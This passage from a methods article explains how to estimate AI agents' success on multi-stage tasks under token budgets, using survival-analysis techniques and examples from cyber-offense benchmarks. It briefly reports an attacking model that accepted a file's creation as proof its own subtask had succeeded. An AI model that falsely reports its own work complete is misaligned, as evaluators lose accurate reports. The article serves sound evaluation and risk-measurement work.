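Good groups may be hard to find. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), written with agents in mind, explains that the ideal score for an unfinished run is its probability of eventual success, but at the start of the run that probability is what the evaluator is trying to estimate. Milestones, which the evaluator already has, are a rough substitute.

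### Measuring stage costs and adding them

In the second method, the evaluator runs separate trials of each stage and records how many tokens each successful trial used. A trial is censored if the limit stops it before it succeeds.

Censored trials still show that finishing the stage takes more than the budget limit. The usual way to include them is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when a study ends before all its patients have recovered or died. At each amount of budget used where at least one trial finished, the evaluator divides the number of trials that finished at that amount (d) by the number still running just before it (n). The estimated probability that the stage remains unfinished after using an amount t is the product of (1 − d/n) over all such amounts up to t.

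Suppose an evaluator runs 100 trials of one stage from the example, 50 with a limit of 2 million tokens and 50 with a limit of 4 million. With typical results, 20 trials finish at 1 million tokens. The 2 million limit then stops 40 trials, and 15 of the 40 still running finish at 3 million.

| Cost | Still running just before | Finish at this cost | Estimated share unfinished afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
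| 1M | 100 | 20 | 0.8 |
| 3M | 40 | 15 | 0.8 × (1 − 15/40) = 0.5 |

The estimate is correct, since half of all attempts finish by 3 million tokens. Simpler calculations give the wrong pass rate. Counting every censored trial as a failure gives 35%, which is too low, and dropping the 40 trials that stopped at 2 million tokens gives 35 out of 60, or 58%, which is too high.

A trial that ends in permanent failure can never finish, however many tokens it is given, so it should not be treated as censored when it fails. If the agent locks itself out of an account after half a million tokens, the evaluator should keep counting the trial as unfinished until it would have reached its own limit. Suppose that the half of attempts that never finish all end in a lockout at half a million tokens. If the evaluator treated them as censored at that point, only attempts that finish would remain, and the estimated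 pass rate would be 100% instead of 50%.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate also assumes that a trial's limit doesn't depend on how the trial is going. *Estimating a population cumulative incidence under calendar time trends* explains that in medical studies the data generally can't show whether this is true. Evaluators don't need to test the assumption if they set every limit in advance, but if they stop trials that look stuck, they break it and the pass rate will come out too high.

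Once the evaluator has a cost distribution for each stage, the remaining work is arithmetic. For two stages with independent costs,

P(T1 + T2 ≤ B) = the sum over all costs c of P(T1 = c) × P(T2 ≤ B − c)

In the example, stage 1 uses 1 million with probability 0.2, leaving 3 million for stage 2, and uses 3 million with probability 0.3, leaving 1 million. The sum is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.16.

Mathematicians call this way of combining two distributions a convolution. For a longer task, the evaluator combines the first two stages into one distribution, then combines that with the third, and so on. A computer can also do this by simulation, randomly drawing a token count for each stage and checking whether the total is within B. It repeats this many thousands of times without using any more of the agent's tokens.

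The same trials give the success rate for other budgets too, as long as the agent doesn't change its behaviour to suit the budget. With a budget of 2 million tokens, the rate in the example is 0.04.

### What low limits leave unknown

This method requires the distribution of each stage's token use, up to B minus the fewest tokens the other stages could use. In the example, that limit is 3 million tokens for each stage. With a lower limit, part of the answer stays unknown no matter how many trials the evaluator runs.

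Suppose both limits are 2 million. The evaluator learns that each stage finishes at 1 million with probability 0.2 and needs more than 2 million with probability 0.8. If none of the censored trials would ever have finished, the full run succeeds only when both stages finish at 1 million, so the rate is 0.04. If they would all have finished by 3 million, the full run also succeeds when exactly one stage finishes at 1 million, which adds 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The data are therefore consistent with any true rate from 0.04 to 0.36.

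Fitting a curve to fill the gap can produce a large error. For example, an exponential distribution with a 20% chance of finishing by 2 million tokens has a mean of about 9 million, and two such stages would both finish within a combined 4 million only 7.4% of the time, less than half the true rate. Another curve that fits the same data would give a different estimate, so an evaluator who has to extrapolate should also report the range of estimates.

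### Stage costs taken from full runs

An evaluator who already has some full runs can use them to measure how much of the budget the first stage uses. Measuring later stages this way is harder, because a run that uses a lot of its budget on stage 1 has little left for stage 2.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they study two successive events, such as developing AIDS after an HIV infection and then dying. The study follows each patient for a limited time, so a long first interval leaves little time to observe the second. *Semiparametric Trend Analysis for Stratified Recurrent Gap Times Under Weak Comparability Constraint* writes the limit on the last interval as the total follow-up time minus the earlier intervals, and a run budget limits the last stage in the same way. Van Keilegom, de Uña-Álvarez and Meira-Machado (2010), in *Nonparametric Location-Scale Models for Censored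 Successive Survival Times*, note that the Kaplan-Meier estimate is sound for the first interval and for the total, but not in general for the second interval.

Whether it fails depends on whether the two costs are related. In 100 full runs of the example, 50 reach stage 2, 20 of them with 3 million tokens left and 30 with 1 million. Counting passes gives 32%, although half of all attempts at stage 2 would finish with enough budget. The Kaplan-Meier estimate corrects this. Ten runs finish stage 2 after using 1 million tokens on it, 24 run out of budget at that point, and six of the remaining 16 finish at 3 million. The estimated pass rate is 1 − 0.8 × (10/16) = 0.5, the correct rate.

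Now suppose that an agent that finds stage 1 easy also tends to find stage 2 easy, perhaps because it understood the task well.

| Cost of stage 1 | Stage 2 costs 1M | Stage 2 costs 3M | Stage 2 never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 3M | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Average over runs that pass stage 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The averages are the same as before. In 100 full runs, ten again finish stage 2 at 1 million tokens. Another 27, all of which struggled with stage 1, then run out of budget. Of the remaining 13, nine finish at 3 million. The estimated pass rate is now 1 − 0.8 × (4/13), or 0.75, because the runs with enough budget left to use many tokens on stage 2 are the least likely to need them.

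Statisticians call this dependent censoring. Wang and Wells (1998), in *Nonparametric estimation of successive duration times under dependent censoring*, measured its effect in simulations with 250 subjects and about half of the second intervals censored. The true probability that a second interval exceeded a chosen length was 31.3%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate averaged 20.6% when the two intervals were strongly related, 26.4% when they were weakly related, and was almost exactly right when they were unrelated.

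Wang and Wells correct the bias by giving more weight to the observations that were most likely to be missing. If only half of the subjects were followed long enough for a particular observation, each of those subjects counts twice. In their simulations, the corrected estimate averaged 30.6% when the relationship was strong.

This can't help if every run has the same budget. In the example, a run that uses 3 million tokens on stage 1 always has 1 million left, so we never observe what it would do with more, and no weight can replace those missing observations. The evaluator would need some runs with a larger budget. With 100 runs at 4 million tokens and 100 at 6 million, half of the runs that use 3 million on stage 1 can use another 3 million on stage 2. Counting those twice brings the estimate back to 0.5. Van Keilegom and colleagues instead assume a particular form for the relationship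 between the token use of the two stages. Runs that use few tokens on stage 1 then supply the information that the others lack, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on that assumption.

Separate stage trials avoid dependent censoring altogether, because every trial gets the same limit, whatever the earlier stage cost.

### Where each method fails

Adding up token use as if the stages were independent also gives the wrong success rate when token use is correlated across stages, even if the evaluator has measured each stage's distribution perfectly. With the probabilities in the last table, this method gives 16%, while a full run succeeds 19% of the time. Carrying the budget forward gives the right answer because an agent that found stage 1 easy starts stage 2 with both its good position and its unused tokens.

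The evaluator can often correct this by pairing the budget used in stage 1 with the budget used in stage 2. Each trial of stage 2 starts from a saved state, and the evaluator adds the budget used in that trial to what the agent had used to reach that state. The share of pairs that total 4 million or less, multiplied by the pass rate for stage 1, is then 0.19.

If the budget counts total tokens, the second method also underestimates token use in the later stages when trials start without the full run's history. Carrying the budget forward avoids this problem because a saved state includes the history.

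When the budget is carried forward, the estimate may depend on very few runs. Suppose only four agents in 100 pass the first stage, and half of the possible states at this milestone are hopeless, as in the earlier example of the missing server address. In one evaluation out of 16, all four agents will be in hopeless states and the estimate will be zero. Running more trials of the later stages can't correct that. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (Lagnoux and Lezaud, 2018) gives a formula that separates this error from the ordinary error in counting successes. In this case, having only four agents pass the first stage adds a standard error of about half the true rate, even with unlimited trials of the later stages.

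Shared ancestors also limit the result by Højmark and colleagues that the chained estimate never has a larger variance than the same number of full runs. Their proof treats the stage estimates as independent, but trials that start from saved states make them dependent. Suppose half of all agents pass stage 1, and half of those reach a state from which they always pass stage 2, while the rest always fail. The success rate is 25%, and 100 full runs give a standard error of 4.3 points. With 100 trials per stage and randomly drawn start states, the standard error is about 5 points, because the second set of trials adds noise and no information. Using every saved state equally often removes the extra noise.

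The number of distinct ancestors can shrink further at every milestone. After several hard stages, all the successful trials may descend from a single run of stage 1. An evaluator should therefore report the estimate together with the number of distinct stage 1 runs that led to the final successes.

A start state written by a person avoids the shortage of survivors but has no record of earlier spending. If the evaluator treats that spending as zero, the agent gets the whole budget for the stage, and the estimate is too high in the same way as with full limits. It is better to draw the spending at random from what agents used when they passed the earlier stages. In the example, a stage 2 trial would then start with 3 million tokens 40% of the time and 1 million 60% of the time, and would pass 32% of the time, which is the correct rate. This method is equivalent to adding the spending from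 each stage, so it also assumes that these amounts are independent. If no agent has ever passed an earlier stage, there is no spending data to draw from, and the evaluator can only test how the result changes with different assumed amounts.

| | Carrying the budget forward | Adding stage costs |
|---|---|---|
| Start states | Saved from the agent's own runs | Saved, or written by a person |
| Related costs | No problem | Bias, unless the evaluator keeps costs in pairs |
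| Agent that sees its budget | Sees the same figure as in a full run | May act differently under a stage limit |
| Order of the trials | One stage after another | All stages at once, if start states are available |
| Results for other budgets | Smaller budgets only | Any budget that the stage limits cover |
| Standard error in the example | 0.029 | 0.027 |

The results for other budgets assume an agent that doesn't adapt to its budget. The standard errors are for 100 trials per stage. The standard error for 100 full runs is 0.037. The gain in precision is small here because success isn't rare at 16%, and it would be much larger for a task with several hard stages.

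An evaluator can also use both methods on one task. Suppose many agents pass the first two stages but only a handful pass the third. The evaluator can carry the budget forward through the first three stages, then test the fourth both from the few saved states and from a written one. For each run from the written state, the amount of budget already used is drawn from the saved runs. If the pass rates from the written and saved states differ by more than chance would explain, the written state is not a fair substitute for the positions that agents reach on their own.

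## Choosing limits and trial numbers for an evaluation

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 hacking puzzles from competitions in which teams search for a hidden string called a flag. An agent could take up to 15 steps when attempting a whole puzzle. The researchers also divided each puzzle into subtasks, each with its own question and answer, and allowed five steps per subtask.

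One puzzle, a login page with a faulty check on one-time passwords, has five subtasks. The agent can spend only five steps on each subtask, but these limits add up to 25, more than the 15 allowed for the whole puzzle. Neither bound derived earlier applies, so a chained estimate could be too high or too low. With three subtasks, the limits would add up to exactly 15 and the estimate would be a lower bound. How to interpret the estimate therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of how many subtasks to write.

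Zhang and colleagues did not calculate a chained estimate, and their subtask results would be a poor basis for one because an agent went on to the next question even after a wrong answer. In the login puzzle, GPT-4o failed to identify the file with the faulty check, but the next question named that file, and the agent later found the flag. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the flag in 17.5% of puzzles without subtasks and 15.0% with them, while GPT-4o found it in 12.5% without subtasks and 17.5% with them. With one attempt at each of 40 puzzles, the differences are one puzzle for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two for GPT-4o. They also combine two opposite effects, because the questions gave hints but the last subtask allowed only a third of the steps available without subtasks.

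The benchmark has since become too easy for agents. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that scores without subtasks rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. *Section 3*, which summarizes the cyber results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that both that model and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on the 35 puzzles Anthropic ran.

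*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 150 steps to break into a web application and 500 to spread through a company network from a machine they can already reach, with a two-hour timeout for both kinds of task. Which limit ends an attempt can depend on the model. GPT-5.5 averaged 85 minutes on a network task, so it usually had time to spare. GLM-5.1 averaged 111 minutes, so the timeout probably stopped many of its attempts before step 500.

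Breaking in and spreading are consecutive phases of an attack. GPT-5.5 exploited 16.1% of the known vulnerabilities in the web tasks and took over 31.7% of the machines in the network tasks. The product of these rates, about 5%, is not the chance of a complete attack, because an attacker may need only one vulnerability to break in and the second rate counts individual machines rather than whole networks.

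To choose better limits, an evaluator needs to know how much each stage uses. Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, recorded the tokens, attempts and time used in each subtask of two attacks on a simulated company network. For each subtask, they calculated how many standard deviations a model was above the average of all models on each measure, then added the three results. High scores clustered in the subtasks where agents steal credentials or move to another machine, and these scores were more widespread in the more complex attack.

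These scores can't be converted into stage limits, because they only compare models on the same subtask. A subtask that takes every model 5 million tokens scores no higher than one that takes them all 100,000. The researchers also analysed only the run that got furthest for each combination of model and setup, which leaves out many failed runs that used a lot of tokens. No agent reached the last three of the ten subtasks in the more complex attack. To set limits, an evaluator needs the raw token counts from all trials.

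### Matching the limits to the claim

A low limit that is the same for every model can be the best choice for comparing them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task on a suite of short cyber tasks, used to keep results comparable over time. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task has to be before they start to fail. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do, and allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks. A low cap also leaves money to test more models and run more trials.

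Claude Mythos Preview has already solved all six of the longest tasks, which would take an expert at least eight hours each, on every attempt, even with the cap of 2.5 million tokens. The cap also affects how models compare. AISI later found that the trend in cyber ability over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

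Multiplying stage success rates can make this distortion much larger. Suppose an older model passes each of four stages 60% of the time with a limit of 1 million tokens and 65% with 10 million, while a newer model's rates are 50% and 90%. At the lower limit, the estimated chance of passing all four stages is 13% for the older model and 6% for the newer one. At the higher limit, the estimates are 18% and 66%.

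To support a claim that a model can't do a task, an evaluator should give every stage the whole run budget. Under the conditions described earlier, the chained estimate is then an upper bound, so a very low estimate is strong evidence for the claim. A high estimate doesn't show whether the model can do the task, because the agent may still be unable to fit all the stages into one budget.

A chained estimate from stage trials with small limits can't support this claim. Suppose each of four stages always takes 1.5 million tokens and the run budget is 10 million. With stage limits of 1 million, every trial fails and the chained estimate is zero, yet every full run succeeds and uses only 6 million tokens. More trials at the same limit would not change the estimate. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 1% from failed stage trials. If those trials had small limits, the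 bound doesn't apply to runs that can use more tokens on a stage.

Small limits are useful for showing that the agent can do the task. If they add up to no more than B, the chained estimate is a lower bound, so even an estimate of 5% is enough, and the evaluator doesn't need to run longer trials.

A risk modeller calculating expected harm needs a central estimate, and the two bounds are often too far apart to provide one. To produce one, the evaluator should carry unspent tokens forward or add up stage costs, as described earlier. Choosing a single matching limit saves no work, because it requires the stages' cost distributions, and an evaluator who has measured those can calculate the full-run rate directly.

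### Whose budget B should be

B should represent what the person using the agent would spend, which may be far more than the evaluator can afford. For a company considering giving a job to an agent, B is the most it would pay for that job. For an evaluation of misuse, B depends on how much the attacker would spend.

Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to test models in a way that matches both the capabilities of potential misuse actors and the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). One of the code's examples is adjusting how much compute the model uses during a test. The institute also found that flexible token limits are among the measures developers report for their cyber evaluations.

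The evaluator still has to estimate how many tokens an attacker could buy. One starting point is a definition in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), although it concerns threats to a developer's own security. It describes non-state attackers as comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If such a group spent $100,000 on tokens, it could afford nearly 1,200 runs of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, at the price of $85 a run given earlier. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $1.19 a run, it could afford 84,000.

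An evaluator has to describe an attacker of this kind with two numbers, the budget per run and the number of runs. If each run has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,200 independent runs is about 70%. The attacker could instead pay for fewer, longer runs, so the evaluator should calculate the result for several ways of dividing the money and report the one best for the attacker. Treating runs against the same target as independent is likely to overstate the chance of success, because the runs may share a cause of failure or alert the defender.

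The difference in price is a reason to state B both in tokens for a named model and in money. AISI also points out that budgets that are too expensive now may become affordable as token prices fall. A value of B based on today's prices could therefore become too small while the model is still in use, particularly if anyone can download it.

An evaluator could try to avoid these assumptions by raising B until the success rate stops increasing, but this may not happen at any budget the evaluator can test. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking for such a plateau. However, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no plateau on two simulated attacks, where performance kept rising with the logarithm of the compute used. Without a plateau, the evaluator can choose B only by deciding whose resources it represents.

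Official guidance offers principles for choosing limits and trial numbers but little help in setting specific values. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends tests that are comparable, close to real use and affordable. These aims conflict when realistic use requires a large budget. The network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, and refers readers to other documents for tests of agents. METR's example safety framework (2025) includes adequate resources among its standards for evaluations.

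### A procedure for setting the limits

An evaluator who wants a central estimate can proceed as follows.

1. Fix B, its unit and the rule for stopping a run before the trials begin.
2. Run long pilot trials of every stage, with the whole of B as the limit.
3. Plot the share of trials that have passed against the budget used, and note which trials failed for good and which were still working at the limit.
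4. Carry budgets forward if the agent passes every stage often enough to supply start states. Otherwise, measure the stage costs separately and add them.
5. Compare the chained estimate with full runs on an easier version of the task.
6. Report the limits and the censored trials with the estimate.

A small pilot can miss successes that take many tokens. If a tenth of trials succeed this way, a pilot of ten trials will include none of them 35% of the time, and a pilot of 30 will include none 4% of the time. If a stage's curve is flat from 3 million tokens up to B in a 30-trial pilot, the evaluator can stop later trials a little after 3 million and lose few successes. If the curve is still rising at B, the trials need to be longer.

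Reading the pilot transcripts can reveal milestones that don't work. In the system that Lohrasbi and colleagues studied, the model that carried out the attack also checked whether each subtask was complete, and it sometimes accepted the creation of a file as proof that a command had worked. Language models that reviewed the runs attributed part of the trouble to the checks or the surrounding software in 72% to 100% of their judgments, depending on the setup. A false pass makes a stage appear to take less work than it does, and the remaining work is counted in a later stage or not at all.

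The international network advises evaluators to adjust a test on one set of data and produce the final result on another. If there is only one task, that means running new trials after the adjustments. Pilot trials should not count towards the reported success rate if they led the evaluator to change a prompt, a milestone or a limit.

The easier version used for the comparison with full runs should keep the same stages. Liu and colleagues made their cyber tasks easier by giving agents more information, such as which web pages had a weakness and what type it was. With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0% on the web tasks and from 31.7% to 46.3% on the network tasks. An evaluator could give the same hints in the stage trials and the full runs. If the true success rate for the easier version is 30%, 50 full runs measure it with a standard error of 6.5 percentage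 points. That is precise enough to show that a chained estimate of 60% is too high, but not that an estimate of 36% is.

If the chained estimate agrees with full runs on the easier version, that is only modest evidence that it is accurate on the harder one, because hints remove some of the searching and retrying that cause the error. In the earlier example with four exponential stages, equal limits caused a much larger error on the harder tasks than on the easiest one. The evaluator can also make full runs of the original task and compare how often they reach an early milestone, which happens often enough to measure, with the chained estimate for that milestone.

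AISI and Irregular ask evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell whether a model failed because it was weak or because a limit was too tight. For stage trials, readers also need to know how many were censored. Suppose an evaluator tests a three-stage task with a run budget of 15 million tokens and a limit of 5 million per stage.

| Stage | Trials | Passed | Failed for good | Censored |
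|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 8 | 10 | 2 |

Counting only the passes gives a full-run rate of 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 6%. If every censored trial would have passed with more tokens, the rate would be 0.65 × 0.75 × 0.5, or 24%. Leaving sampling error aside, the true rate lies between these figures, but a reader who saw only the three pass rates would not know about this gap. Most of it comes from stage 2, so the evaluator should run longer trials there first.

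### Dividing the evaluator's own spending

The evaluator also has a budget, which limits the number of trials. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes 21,730 agent runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, that cost $40,000 in total. The average run cost less than $2, but the cost of testing one agent on one benchmark varied by four orders of magnitude. Stages of a single task can also differ greatly in cost, so running the same number of trials at each may be wasteful.

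Let N be the number of trials of a stage and p its success rate. The measured rate then has variance p(1 − p)/N. What matters for a product is the error as a share of the rate, so we divide by p² and get (1 − p)/(p × N). If the stage estimates are independent and these values are small, they approximately add up. The relative variance of the chained estimate is then about

(1 − p1)/(p1 × N1) + ... + (1 − pn)/(pn × Nn)

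Let ci be the average cost of a trial of stage i, including trials that fail. One more trial of that stage reduces the sum by about (1 − pi)/(pi × Ni²) and costs ci. If the reduction per token is greater at one stage than at another, the evaluator should move tokens to it. At the best division, (1 − pi)/(pi × ci × Ni²) is therefore the same for every stage, which means that

Ni is proportional to √((1 − pi)/(pi × ci))

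Suppose one stage has a success rate of 0.5 and uses 1 million tokens per trial, and another has a success rate of 0.1 and uses 4 million. The square roots of (1 − p)/(pt), where p is the success rate and t is millions of tokens per trial, are 1 and 1.5, so the harder stage gets 1.5 trials for each trial of the easier one. Together these use 7 million tokens, so a budget of 100 million allows about 14 trials of the easier stage and 21 of the harder one.

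The formula makes no practical difference in this example. Its 14 trials of the easier stage and 21 of the harder one give a standard error of 73% of the true success rate, compared with 72% for 20 trials of each. Splitting the tokens equally between the stages would be worse, because it would allow 50 and 12 trials and give a standard error of 89%. The larger problem is that 100 million tokens are too few. In 11% of evaluations, the agent would fail all 21 trials of the harder stage and the estimate would be zero. Reducing the standard error to 30% would take 78 and 117 trials, which would use 546 million tokens.

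The formula helps much more when the easier stage uses more tokens per trial. Suppose an agent passes one stage 90% of the time at 20 million tokens per trial, and another 10% of the time at 1 million. With 200 million tokens, the evaluator could run nine trials of each, with a standard error of about 100%. The best division is about three trials of the first stage and 140 of the second, which reduces the standard error to 32%.

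Three trials would be too few if the next stage starts from saved states, because all 140 later trials would trace back to at most three earlier ones. The formula does not account for this, so an evaluator who carries budgets forward should run more early-stage trials than it gives, or start the later stages from a written state as well.

The success rates and costs have to come from the pilot, but rough values are good enough. If a stage's true success rate is 0.05 but the pilot estimate is 0.1, the stage should have had about 1.45 times as many trials.

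The formula doesn't work for a stage that the agent never passes, because the estimate of p is then zero. This usually happens when the evaluator wants to show that a model can't do a task. After N failures and no passes, the evaluator can be 97.5% confident that the success rate is below 1 − 0.025^(1/N), which is about 3.7/N for large N. With two such stages, multiplying the limits gives an upper bound on the product of their success rates with at least 95% confidence. For large numbers of trials, this bound is lowest when both stages get the same number of tokens.

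Suppose each trial of these two stages has the whole run budget as its limit, but trials end after an average of 1 million tokens in the first stage and 4 million in the second because the agent gives up or locks itself out. Dividing 100 million tokens equally between the stages allows 50 trials of the first and 12 of the second, and if all of them fail, the upper bound is 1.9%. If the same tokens were used for 20 trials of each stage and all of them failed, the upper bound would be 2.8%.
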